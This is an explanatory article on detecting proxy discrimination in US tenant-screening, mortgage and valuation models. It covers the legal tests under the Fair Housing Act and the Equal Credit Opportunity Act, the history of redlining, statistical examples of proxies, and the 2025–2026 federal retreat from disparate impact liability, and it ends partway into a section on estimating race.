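# Detecting Proxy Discrimination in Housing and Lending Models: Legal Tests, Statistics and Evidence

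## What proxy discrimination is, and how housing practice produced it

Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a variable, or a combination of variables, that stands in for a trait such as race, sex or disability. The law forbids landlords and lenders to base decisions on these traits, which lawyers call protected characteristics. A postcode, a surname, a criminal record or the past value of a home can be a proxy. In the United States, software now scores tenants, prices mortgages and values houses, usually without any field for race. Anyone who tests such software has to find out whether its other inputs act as proxies for race.

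Mary Louis, a Black woman in Malden, Massachusetts, applied in spring 2021 for an apartment at the Granada Highlands complex. A federal housing voucher covered about 69 per cent of her rent. According to the amended complaint that the National Consumer Law Center (2022) and other lawyers filed for her, the management company relied on a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening firm that scores applicants from 200 to 800. She scored below the required minimum of 443, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Louis offered references from two landlords and evidence that she had paid rent on time for at least 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

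SafeRent disclosed that its inputs were credit-bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and evictions. Race was not among them, but the plaintiffs said it entered indirectly through the credit data. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, and Black consumers were about two and a half times as likely as white consumers to have a "subprime" score. A landlord who sets a cut-off on a measure built largely from such scores will reject Black applicants more often, unless another input offsets the gap. The formula also ignored housing vouchers, though public housing authorities in Massachusetts pay, on average, over 73 per cent of a voucher-holder's rent directly to the landlord.

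No court decided whether this account was right. A federal judge let the fair housing claim proceed in July 2023 and approved a settlement of up to $2.275 million in November 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent admitted no fault, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The medians above are for consumers' ordinary credit scores nationwide. A trial would have had to establish how closely SafeRent's own scores followed them.

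### How neighbourhood came to stand for race

Credit histories differ by race partly because family wealth does, and for most of the twentieth century an American family's wealth depended heavily on where it could buy a house. After the Supreme Court struck down city ordinances that zoned blocks by race in 1917, developers and neighbours increasingly used racial covenants, deed clauses that barred owners from selling or letting to Black people and often to Jewish or Asian people. Courts enforced these clauses until the Supreme Court's 1948 decision in *Shelley v. Kraemer*.

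The Federal Housing Administration, which Congress created in 1934, built the same exclusion into mortgage lending. The agency insured private lenders against default on mortgages that met its standards. In its underwriting manual of the 1930s, it told valuers to look for protection against "inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants as one such protection. Race thus became a factor in rating a location's risk, and a Black family with a steady income could be denied an insured mortgage because of where the home was.

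A separate agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew the maps that most people now associate with redlining. Congress set it up in 1933 to refinance distressed mortgages. Later that decade, its staff worked with local lenders and estate agents to grade neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A (green) to D (red, labelled "hazardous"). Neighbourhoods with Black residents nearly always received a D.

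Researchers disagree about how much the maps themselves caused. The historian Kenneth Jackson, who brought them to wide notice in the 1980s, argued that they spread a racial method of appraisal through private lending. Amy Hillier's research on Philadelphia challenged this view, finding that the Corporation did not circulate its maps widely, that it made loans in red areas itself, and that lenders had avoided some of those areas before the Corporation graded them. The economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared blocks on either side of the map lines and, after allowing for existing differences, found lower home ownership, lower house values and more segregation on the lower-graded side in the decades that followed. Price Fishback and colleagues examined loan records in three cities and emphasised the role of the Federal Housing Administration, which had largely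 shut out Black borrowers and inner-city districts before the maps existed.

The last two findings are compatible, since a map can have had some effect while another agency did more. The dispute needs to be settled before an analyst can use a 1930s grade as a measure of past lending discrimination, but not before checking whether an address predicts race today, because covenants, federal underwriting and private refusals all promoted segregation. The complaint in Louis's case cites an Urban Institute estimate of the wealth gap that followed: the average white family held $121,000 more than the average nonwhite family in 1963, and over $700,000 more than the average Black or Hispanic family in 2016.

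### What the two statutes forbid

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling to any person", because of race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status (living with children) in 1988. The Act also covers the terms of a sale or lease, advertisements, home loans, appraisals and brokerage, so it binds landlords, sellers, agents, lenders and appraisers. Its narrow exemptions mainly cover owner-occupied buildings of up to four units and some owners who sell or let a single-family house without an agent. The Act does not prohibit discrimination based on income or voucher use, so Louis brought her race claim under the Act and her voucher claim under Massachusetts law.

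The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits any creditor from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction. It originally covered discrimination based on sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Mortgage lenders must comply with both this Act and the Fair Housing Act, while landlords who extend no credit must comply only with the Fair Housing Act.

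Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and it includes the deliberate use of a proxy. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), an age discrimination case, an employer was accused of dismissing a worker because his pension was about to vest. The Supreme Court treated years of service as distinct from age, although the two rise together, but added that the case would differ if the employer had targeted pension status on the assumption that such workers were older. Knowing that a decision will harm a group is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Court required that the decision-maker act "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, considers such doctrines close to useless against a learned model, since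 statistical optimisation has no intent. A plaintiff alleging disparate treatment therefore has to find intent in the people who build or buy the model.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, also calls it "discriminatory effect". The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at much higher rates and were unrelated to the work. In a disparate impact case, a court considers first the disparity, then the defendant's justification, and finally whether a less harmful alternative exists. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. Bains, a civil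 rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in January 2026, says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too, but the Court has never ruled on whether it does. Since April 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the doctrine, which leaves enforcement mainly to states and private plaintiffs.

### Three senses of "proxy discrimination"

Writers use the term "proxy discrimination" in three senses. In the deliberate sense, someone chooses a neutral criterion to exclude a group. In the predictive sense, a variable is useful to a model because it correlates with membership in the group, whether or not anyone knows it. In the correlational sense, the term covers any variable that correlates with group membership and produces a disparity, even if the variable has strong predictive value for other reasons.

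Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define the predictive sense of proxy discrimination in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They require that a neutral practice disproportionately harm a protected group, and that its usefulness to the discriminator come at least partly from that disproportionate harm. Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, the inherited mutations that raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included each applicant's genetic predisposition. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though Black customers pay the higher premiums, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included each applicant's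 race.

The same idea has a simple algebraic form, which Prince and Schwarcz take from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a variable X and on group membership R:

Y = a + bX + cR + error

A model that fits Y to X alone will give X the coefficient b + cd, where d is the average increase in R for each unit increase in X. Here b is how much Y changes with X among people of the same group, and cd, which economists call omitted-variable bias, is the part of the coefficient that arises because X also predicts R. Predictive proxy discrimination requires cd to differ from zero. The correlational sense requires only that d differ from zero and that the group fare worse.

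A postcode can be a proxy in all three senses. Redlining is the standard deliberate case. Prince and Schwarcz describe banks and insurers that declined to serve mostly Black areas after statutes barred them from considering race. For the predictive sense, suppose a city has one postcode that is 80 per cent Black and 20 per cent white, and another with the reverse proportions. In both, courts record evictions against 10 per cent of Black tenants and 5 per cent of white tenants. The overall rate is therefore 9 per cent in the first postcode and 6 per cent in the second. A model without race will rate the first as riskier by three percentage points, although tenants of the same race have the same eviction rate in both. Here b is zero, and the postcode's whole effect comes from its correlation with race. Real postcodes also differ in flood risk and local price trends, which matter to a lender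 whoever the borrower is, so in practice b is seldom zero and a postcode is only partly a proxy. The correlational sense applies wherever neighbourhoods are segregated and the model gives minority areas worse scores.

Credit scores are harder to classify. The plaintiffs in Louis's case did not allege that anyone chose the score in order to exclude Black tenants, so the deliberate sense does not apply. The correlational sense clearly does, given the medians. The classification then depends on why the score predicts outcomes. Lenders' scores estimate the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, which is a different obligation from rent, and the plaintiffs argue that the scores provide little information about tenancy. Critics make the same charge about credit data in insurance. Prince and Schwarcz think it plausible that these data predict claims by standing in for income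 or race, but they think much of the available evidence suggests instead that the data measure how careful people are. That evidence concerns car and home insurance, so applying it to tenants would require a new test on tenancy data.

A landlord who bans all applicants with criminal records in order to keep Black tenants out commits disparate treatment. Even without that motive, criminal records correlate with race, because arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as who offends. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews American crime data against Black citizens. A record can also be too coarse to help a landlord judge how someone would behave as a tenant. The article *A Home for Digital Equity* describes Carmen Arroyo, a Latina woman in Connecticut who asked for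 her severely disabled son to move in with her. The screening report showed the leasing agent only the words "Records Found". The record was a 2014 retail theft charge that was eventually dismissed. A flag that doesn't distinguish a dismissed shoplifting charge from a conviction for violence gives a landlord little information about conduct, and any predictive power it has may come largely from other things that vary with race and policing.

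What a tester has to show depends on which sense is used. Swisher would have the law presume discrimination whenever a model's classifications share more than a set amount of information with a protected characteristic, without asking which part of the model's predictive power comes from its correlation with that characteristic. That threshold is hard to set. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, observes that there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrisome. Income also correlates with race, yet few people would forbid a mortgage lender to consider it. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not rule out income outright, but applying it requires data on each person's race, which landlords and many lenders do not hold. Disparate impact law in effect begins with the correlational sense and comes near the predictive one only when the defendant offers a justification.

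### Why deleting the race column fails

A traditional scorecard uses weights that a person chose and could defend. In a learned model, a computer sets the weights by searching past cases for the combination of inputs that best predicts a target variable, such as default, eviction or sale price. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), the starting point for much of the later legal writing, explains how this process can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) summarises that account as five routes to discrimination. The developer may define the target in a way that disadvantages a group, for instance by counting anyone with an eviction filing as a bad tenant, even if the tenant won the case. The recorded outcomes may reflect earlier prejudice, and the sample may over-represent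 people whom the authorities watched more closely. The choice of inputs can leave out facts that would have helped a group, as the voucher would have helped Louis. The fifth route is proxies, which can cause discrimination even after a developer has removed race from the data.

The reason is that the other columns still contain the information in the deleted one, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. Each column may reveal only a little. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants are Black, so the odds that an unknown applicant is Black are 1 to 4, and that one answer on the form is 1.5 times as common among Black applicants as among others. An applicant who gives that answer has a 27 per cent chance of being Black. If an applicant gives ten such answers, and the answers are independent of one another within each group, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times and the chance rises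 to about 94 per cent. No single answer would look like a proxy to a reviewer. Removing the obvious proxies does not solve the problem either, because, as Prince and Schwarcz argue, the fitting process then puts weight on less obvious ones.

Independence is a strong assumption. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, using the medical records of 7.7 million American patients. They tried to predict each patient's race first from name and address, then with over 1,000 further variables, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans. The extra variables helped little, and race remained hard to predict. Lending data may differ, however. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so an audit that checked only ZIP codes would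 have missed the stronger proxy.

A model will not necessarily use race just because race can be recovered from the data. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by a learned model virtually inevitable only where the forbidden trait predicts the target in a way that the permitted data cannot capture more directly. Race predicts missed payments without causing them, because in an unequal society it is correlated with things like smaller savings and less secure work. When an applicant's file measures savings and job security badly, the model uses variables correlated with race in their place. Good measurements leave race with little to add, so the model gains little by reconstructing it, though the racial disparity may persist.

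Biased outcomes make this worse, because a model trained on them predicts them more accurately if it tracks race. Ceccon and colleagues ran controlled experiments on seven datasets, none of them about housing. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and varied how well the remaining inputs revealed group membership. They then measured fairness on unaltered data. Removing group members did less damage than the literature usually assumes, while combining proxies with falsified outcomes could do far more damage. Housing data are at risk of that combination, because eviction filings and sale prices record the decisions of landlords, courts and buyers, including prejudiced ones.

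The systems differ in what they produce. Tenant-screening products return a score, as in Louis's case, or a filter result, as in Arroyo's. Mortgage underwriting models help decide who gets a loan, and pricing models set what it costs, so a lender can approve two groups equally often and still charge one of them more. Automated valuation models estimate a home's value from past sales, without a human appraiser, and can reproduce earlier buyers' and appraisers' undervaluation of homes in Black neighbourhoods. Advertising systems choose who sees a listing, and a person who never sees it has no refusal to challenge. Assistants built on language models, which answer rental enquiries or suggest neighbourhoods, process free text, where a name, a dialect or the mention of a church can convey race without a separate data field that could be removed.

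## Deciding which legal claim the test must serve

Suppose a mortgage model approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to prove that gap first. In a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff has to show that someone meant to sort applicants by race, and the gap is only some evidence of that. A tester who does not know which claim is at stake can easily measure the wrong thing.

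This can happen with regression, the usual tool for comparing similar applicants. When loan officers decide by hand, an analyst can test whether race still predicts approval among applicants with the same income, debts and credit score. If it does, the officers may have treated applicants differently because of race. A model that uses only those three inputs makes the same decision for any applicants who share the same values, so the same test will find no effect of race, even if the inputs are strong proxies for it. That finding does not rebut a disparate impact claim or show whether anyone chose the inputs to disadvantage a group.

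### How the effects test reached housing

*Griggs*, the 1971 case about Duke Power's diploma and test requirements, arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The Supreme Court relied partly on census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. Once the workers had shown this kind of racial disparity, the company had to show that its requirements were related to the job. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that workers could still win by showing that another selection method would serve the employer with a smaller racial effect.

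Federal appeals courts soon applied the idea to housing. Black Jack, a nearly all-white suburb of St Louis, banned new apartment buildings after a plan emerged to build subsidised, integrated housing there. The Eighth Circuit held in *United States v. City of Black Jack* (1974) that the plaintiff had to prove only that the ban actually or predictably resulted in discrimination. The ban shut out about 85 per cent of the Black residents of the metropolitan area. The city cited traffic, schools and property values to defend the ban, but the court found no evidence for any of these concerns.

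Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb with 27 Black residents among 64,000, refused to rezone land for a similar project. In 1977 the Supreme Court rejected the constitutional claim because the plaintiffs had not proved a discriminatory purpose, and it sent the case back for a ruling under the Fair Housing Act. The Seventh Circuit then held that effect alone could violate the Act in some circumstances. It weighed the strength of the effect, any evidence of intent, the town's interest in refusing, and whether the plaintiffs wanted the town to provide housing or only to stop obstructing it. The court also distinguished harm that falls more heavily on one group from the perpetuation of segregation. The first effect was fairly weak because Black people made up about 40 per cent of those eligible for the project. The second was potentially strong because the town was overwhelmingly white.

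In *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo* (1977), the Third Circuit considered Philadelphia's obstruction of a public housing project in a white neighbourhood. It held that discriminatory effect alone was enough to shift the burden of proof to the city. The city then had to prove that its actions served a genuine interest and that no less discriminatory alternative would have served that interest.

HUD put a single version of the test into a regulation in 2013. It has three steps:

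1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. That can be a disparate impact on a group, or the creation or reinforcement of segregated housing.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. It needs evidence for this, and a hypothetical justification does not count.
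3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

At each step, the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. For the mortgage model, the plaintiff would need to show the gap in approval rates at step one, and the lender would need to show at step two that its score predicts default. At step three, the plaintiff would need a second model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. A segregation claim needs different data from the start, because the tester has to show where approved applicants end up living.

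### *Inclusive Communities* and robust causality

The Supreme Court held in 2015, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims. The case concerned the federal tax credits that Texas distributes to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas non-profit that helps mostly Black voucher-holders find homes in white suburbs, argued that the state agency approved too many credits in Black areas and too few in white ones. About 92 per cent of the tax-credit units in Dallas were in census tracts where white people were a minority. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which concerns the result of an action rather than its motive. He also noted that all nine appeals courts to consider the question had accepted such claims by the time Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that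 Congress left their rulings in place.

The opinion also requires a plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity to identify a policy of the defendant and show that the policy caused the disparity. The Court called this requirement robust causality and said it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. Defendants must also be allowed to explain their policies, and courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". In 2016 the trial court ruled against the Project because it had challenged the combined result of many discretionary decisions without isolating a policy that produced that result.

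Appeals courts have since disagreed about what it means to create a disparity. *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018) concerned a Virginia mobile home park that required every adult resident to prove legal immigration status. The plaintiffs estimated that the policy could exclude 36.4 per cent of the state's Latino population and 3.6 per cent of everyone else, and the Fourth Circuit accepted this as enough to show causation. A year later the Fifth Circuit rejected the Inclusive Communities Project's claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers, reasoning that the landlords had not caused Black households to make up most of the region's voucher-holders.

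The disagreement matters for any model that uses credit data, because the gap in credit scores existed before the lender adopted the model. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, comparing approval rates may be enough. A tester preparing for the Fifth Circuit's approach would also run the same applicants through another rule, such as the lender's previous scorecard. If the old scorecard approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, its gap is 10 points, so the new model accounts for 8 of the 18 points in the present gap. Differences that existed beforehand cannot explain those 8 points, because both runs use the same applicants.

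### HUD's defences for predictive models

In August 2019 HUD proposed a new rule, which it presented as an application of *Inclusive Communities*. Plaintiffs would have had to allege five separate elements, including robust causality, before a case could proceed. The proposal also offered three defences to a defendant whose model had produced the disparity:

- The defendant could list the model's main inputs and show that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic, and that the model predicted credit risk or something similarly valid.
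- It could show that a recognised third party had built or maintained the model as an industry standard, and that the defendant was using it as intended.
- It could produce a neutral expert who had validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

The first and third defences would have tested inputs one at a time, so inputs that reveal race only in combination would have passed. The second would have helped a landlord who bought a score from a tenant-screening company, regardless of the score's effects. HUD reasoned that the plaintiff should sue the company responsible for the design, but a tenant often cannot tell which company that is.

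In the final rule of September 2020, HUD replaced all three defences with a broader one for any policy meant to predict an outcome. A defendant could show that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact on the protected group compared with similar people outside it. Using loans as an example, HUD reasoned that if a lender holds Black applicants to an unnecessarily strict standard, those who meet it should default less often than white borrowers, so if they default as often or more, the standard was not too strict.

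That inference can fail, because the average borrower in a group may be far from the cut-off. Suppose a model approves everyone whose predicted risk of default is 12 per cent or less, and its use of postcodes causes it to overstate the risk of every applicant in group B by four percentage points. The table shows the true risks of 100 approved borrowers in each group.

| True risk of default | Group A borrowers | Group B borrowers |
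|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 20 |
| 8% | 10 | 80 |
| 12% | 10 | 0 |
| Expected defaults | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The lender has rejected every group B applicant with a true risk of 12 per cent while approving group A applicants with the same risk. It still appears to have a defence, because group B borrowers default almost twice as often. A comparison at the cut-off would show the error, because among borrowers with a predicted risk of 12 per cent, 12 per cent default in group A and 8 per cent in group B. The defence would have depended largely on whether courts read "similar people" to require that narrower comparison.

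The 2020 rule never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts postponed it with a preliminary injunction on 25 October 2020, as HUD (2026) recounts in its latest proposal. HUD restored the 2013 test in March 2023, without any special defence for models.

### The federal position in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and to review their regulations. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the order's practical effect depends on what each agency does.

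The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has gone furthest. Regulation B, which contains those rules, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deletes that test and adds a statement that the Act does not provide for one. It took effect on 21 July 2026. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and the CFPB adopted it unchanged even though most of the commenters it describes, from individuals to state attorneys general, opposed it.

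Under the rule's new official comment, the Act still covers neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. A lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers therefore remains liable. Despite lenders' requests, the CFPB would not confirm that they may estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and it left to the courts whether a statistical imbalance alone can prove disparate treatment. The same amendments limit the ban on discouraging applicants to statements of intent to discriminate, according to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. This makes the Act less useful against a lender whose advertising merely passes over Black neighbourhoods.

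HUD has moved more slowly. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to delete its three-step test and leave the standard to the courts, partly on the grounds that its rules presume discrimination whenever outcomes vary at all. That misdescribes the 2013 test, which requires the plaintiff to prove causation and then lets the defendant justify the practice. HUD's stronger reason is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A court may therefore give the regulation little weight whether or not HUD keeps it.

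In a supplementary notice of 10 August, HUD (2026) proposed a similar repeal in its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds recipients of federal money such as public housing authorities. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce the effects provisions of Title VI rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so this repeal would mainly end HUD's own power to enforce them. Comments closed on 9 October. HUD appears not to have issued a final rule on either proposal by early December 2026, so the three-step test is still formally in force. But the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for landlords, describes an enforcement policy that gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination.

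### Claims that remain

The Fair Housing Act and the 2015 precedent bind the courts whatever HUD does, and private plaintiffs can rely on both, so the CFPB's rule has a limited effect on housing. A mortgage lender is subject to both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it still faces disparate impact claims, while a credit card company using the same model does not.

Disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are now uncertain. The Ninth Circuit accepted one in 1982, and two other appeals courts have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. After *Loper Bright*, courts owe the CFPB's new reading of the Act no more deference than its old one. However, the Act protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so lenders may escape liability for what they do while the new rule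 stands. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

State law can be stricter than federal law. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on 15 December 2025, covering housing and home lending among other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. According to the association, the rule lets a plaintiff rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.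 The association also says that in housing and lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If this opponent's description is right, a lender's test for New Jersey has to include a search for such alternatives, which federal law leaves to the plaintiff. The association calls this burden a reversal of federal law. It differs from HUD's 2013 test but is close to what the Third Circuit required in *Rizzo*.

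In September 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen other states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a lender still has to check each state's law. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has also passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

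### The argument over disparate impact

The CFPB's main objection to disparate impact in lending is textual. The employment statute forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. Both phrases describe effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase and forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed traits. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an age discrimination case, a plurality of the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under a paragraph with effects language and noted that the adjacent paragraph, which lacked such language, did not support them.

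Opponents of the rule have a good counterexample in the section of the Fair Housing Act that governs mortgages and appraisals. It also lacks effects language, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it permits disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that this section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, in which the committee told courts they could consider the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak to supply what the statute omits. A judge who starts from the text alone could well agree with the CFPB, while one who gives weight to Congress's recorded purpose probably would not. The dispute does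 not affect disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has already allowed.

Critics also argue that the doctrine pushes companies towards racial balancing. A lender that fears liability for a gap has to examine its results by race, and the easiest way to remove the gap may be to treat applicants differently because of race. The critics say the doctrine therefore conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. HUD and the CFPB cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. Justice Scalia raised the same conflict in 2009, though no majority of the Court has held disparate impact liability unconstitutional.

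Commenters who opposed the CFPB's rule replied that the Harvard case did not concern disparate impact, and that the CFPB had given no example of a lender adjusting its policies to meet racial targets. They added that a lender can approve one creditworthy applicant without rejecting another, whereas a university has a fixed number of places. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court had also tried to meet the objection by requiring robust causality and allowing defendants to justify their policies, both of which reduce the pressure to equalise results.

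The objection is more persuasive against some responses to a disparity than others. A lender that sets a lower cut-off for Black applicants is plainly treating individuals by race. A lender that measures its approval rates by race and then replaces an input that predicts nothing useful is applying the same rule to everyone, though it looked at race to find the problem. Courts have not settled which model repairs between these two are lawful.

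The CFPB also argues that disparate treatment law protects consumers adequately, and that the threat of disparate impact suits could discourage AI models that would expand access to credit. Its opponents answer that intent is hardest to prove in automated lending. The state attorneys general add that disparate impact claims can expose well-disguised deliberate discrimination. The opponents have the stronger argument for learned models, because a law limited to intent has no remedy for people harmed by a proxy that nobody chose.

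### What intent can mean for a learned proxy

The CFPB's new comment combines two elements: whether a criterion functions as a proxy, and whether someone designed or applied it with the intention of disadvantaging a group. A tester can measure the first, but no statistic measures the second directly. A developer who adds an input to screen out a religious minority has that intention, unlike one whose model picks up a proxy unnoticed. The hard case is a developer who receives a test report showing that a postcode predicts outcomes mainly by conveying race, and keeps it because it makes the model more accurate.

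The Supreme Court's *Feeney* decision favours the developer, who acted in spite of the harm, not because of it. But accuracy is not a complete defence to disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more for their pensions because women, on average, live longer. The generalisation was true and the employer bore women no ill will, but the Court still found discrimination because the employer had used sex to predict how long employees would live. In *Hazen Paper*, the pension-vesting case, the Court did not rule out similar reasoning about proxies.

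Suppose, as in the earlier eviction example, that a postcode improves the prediction only by indicating race. A developer who knows this and keeps the postcode for its accuracy is knowingly using race to predict, much as the employer in *Manhart* used sex. The Supreme Court has not applied this reasoning to a learned model, and a judge could still follow *Feeney*. The argument is weaker if the postcode also carries information about flood risk or local prices. A tester can then replace the postcode with direct measures of those things. If the model predicts just as well and the developer still insists on keeping the postcode, the inference of intent is stronger.

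Plaintiffs may be able to quote one passage in the CFPB's rule against a lender that ignored a warning about a proxy. Under the credit statute, punitive damages depend partly on how intentional the violation was, and commenters argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. However, the passage concerns damages, and the new comment requires an intention to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

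Plaintiffs usually prove intent with circumstantial evidence. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed evidence that can show intent, including the impact of a decision, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. HUD accepts in its August notice that impact can be a factor in judging intent, so statistical tests keep some value even under a law limited to disparate treatment. For a model, the other evidence would include records of why developers chose each input, the dates of fairness tests, the messages that followed them and any skipped review of an input, which the team would have to explain.

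This gives companies a reason not to test, because a test creates a record of what they knew. Congress tried to reduce the problem in 1996 by making a lender's self-test privileged if the lender acts to correct what it finds. Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that generate new information, such as sending trained applicants to a branch. Analyses of existing loan files, which include most tests of a model, do not qualify. Lenders often have their lawyers commission the work so they can claim attorney-client privilege instead.

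The table sets out the main theories available in December 2026, with the evidence that suits each.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment through direct use of a protected characteristic | The decision-maker used race or another protected characteristic | Input lists and code; decisions that change when only the protected characteristic changes |
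| Disparate treatment through a proxy (both federal statutes) | Someone chose, designed or applied a neutral criterion in order to disadvantage a group | Tests of whether the input works by conveying the characteristic; design records, messages and departures from normal procedure |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | A specific policy caused a disparity; if the defendant justifies the policy, a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest | Outcome rates by group; results for the same applicants under another rule; a competing model |
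| Perpetuation of segregation under the Fair Housing Act | A policy creates, reinforces or perpetuates segregated housing | Maps and census data; where accepted and rejected applicants live or would have lived |
| Disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | First, that the Act allows the claim, which the CFPB now denies; then much the same as under the Fair Housing Act | The same outcome data, with legal argument about the statute and the good-faith defence |
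| Disparate impact in New Jersey, as the lenders' suit describes it | A disparity, which population figures can establish; the business must then justify the policy and rule out alternatives | Census or applicant data from the plaintiff; a documented search for alternatives from the business |

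## Estimating race when it was not recorded

Mortgage lenders usually have the data needed to compare outcomes by race, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most of them to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity and to report the answers along with the lending decision. For most other credit, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask, with a few exceptions such as a voluntary question for a self-test. A car lender may therefore be unable to use its own files to confirm or refute a claim about racial disparities.

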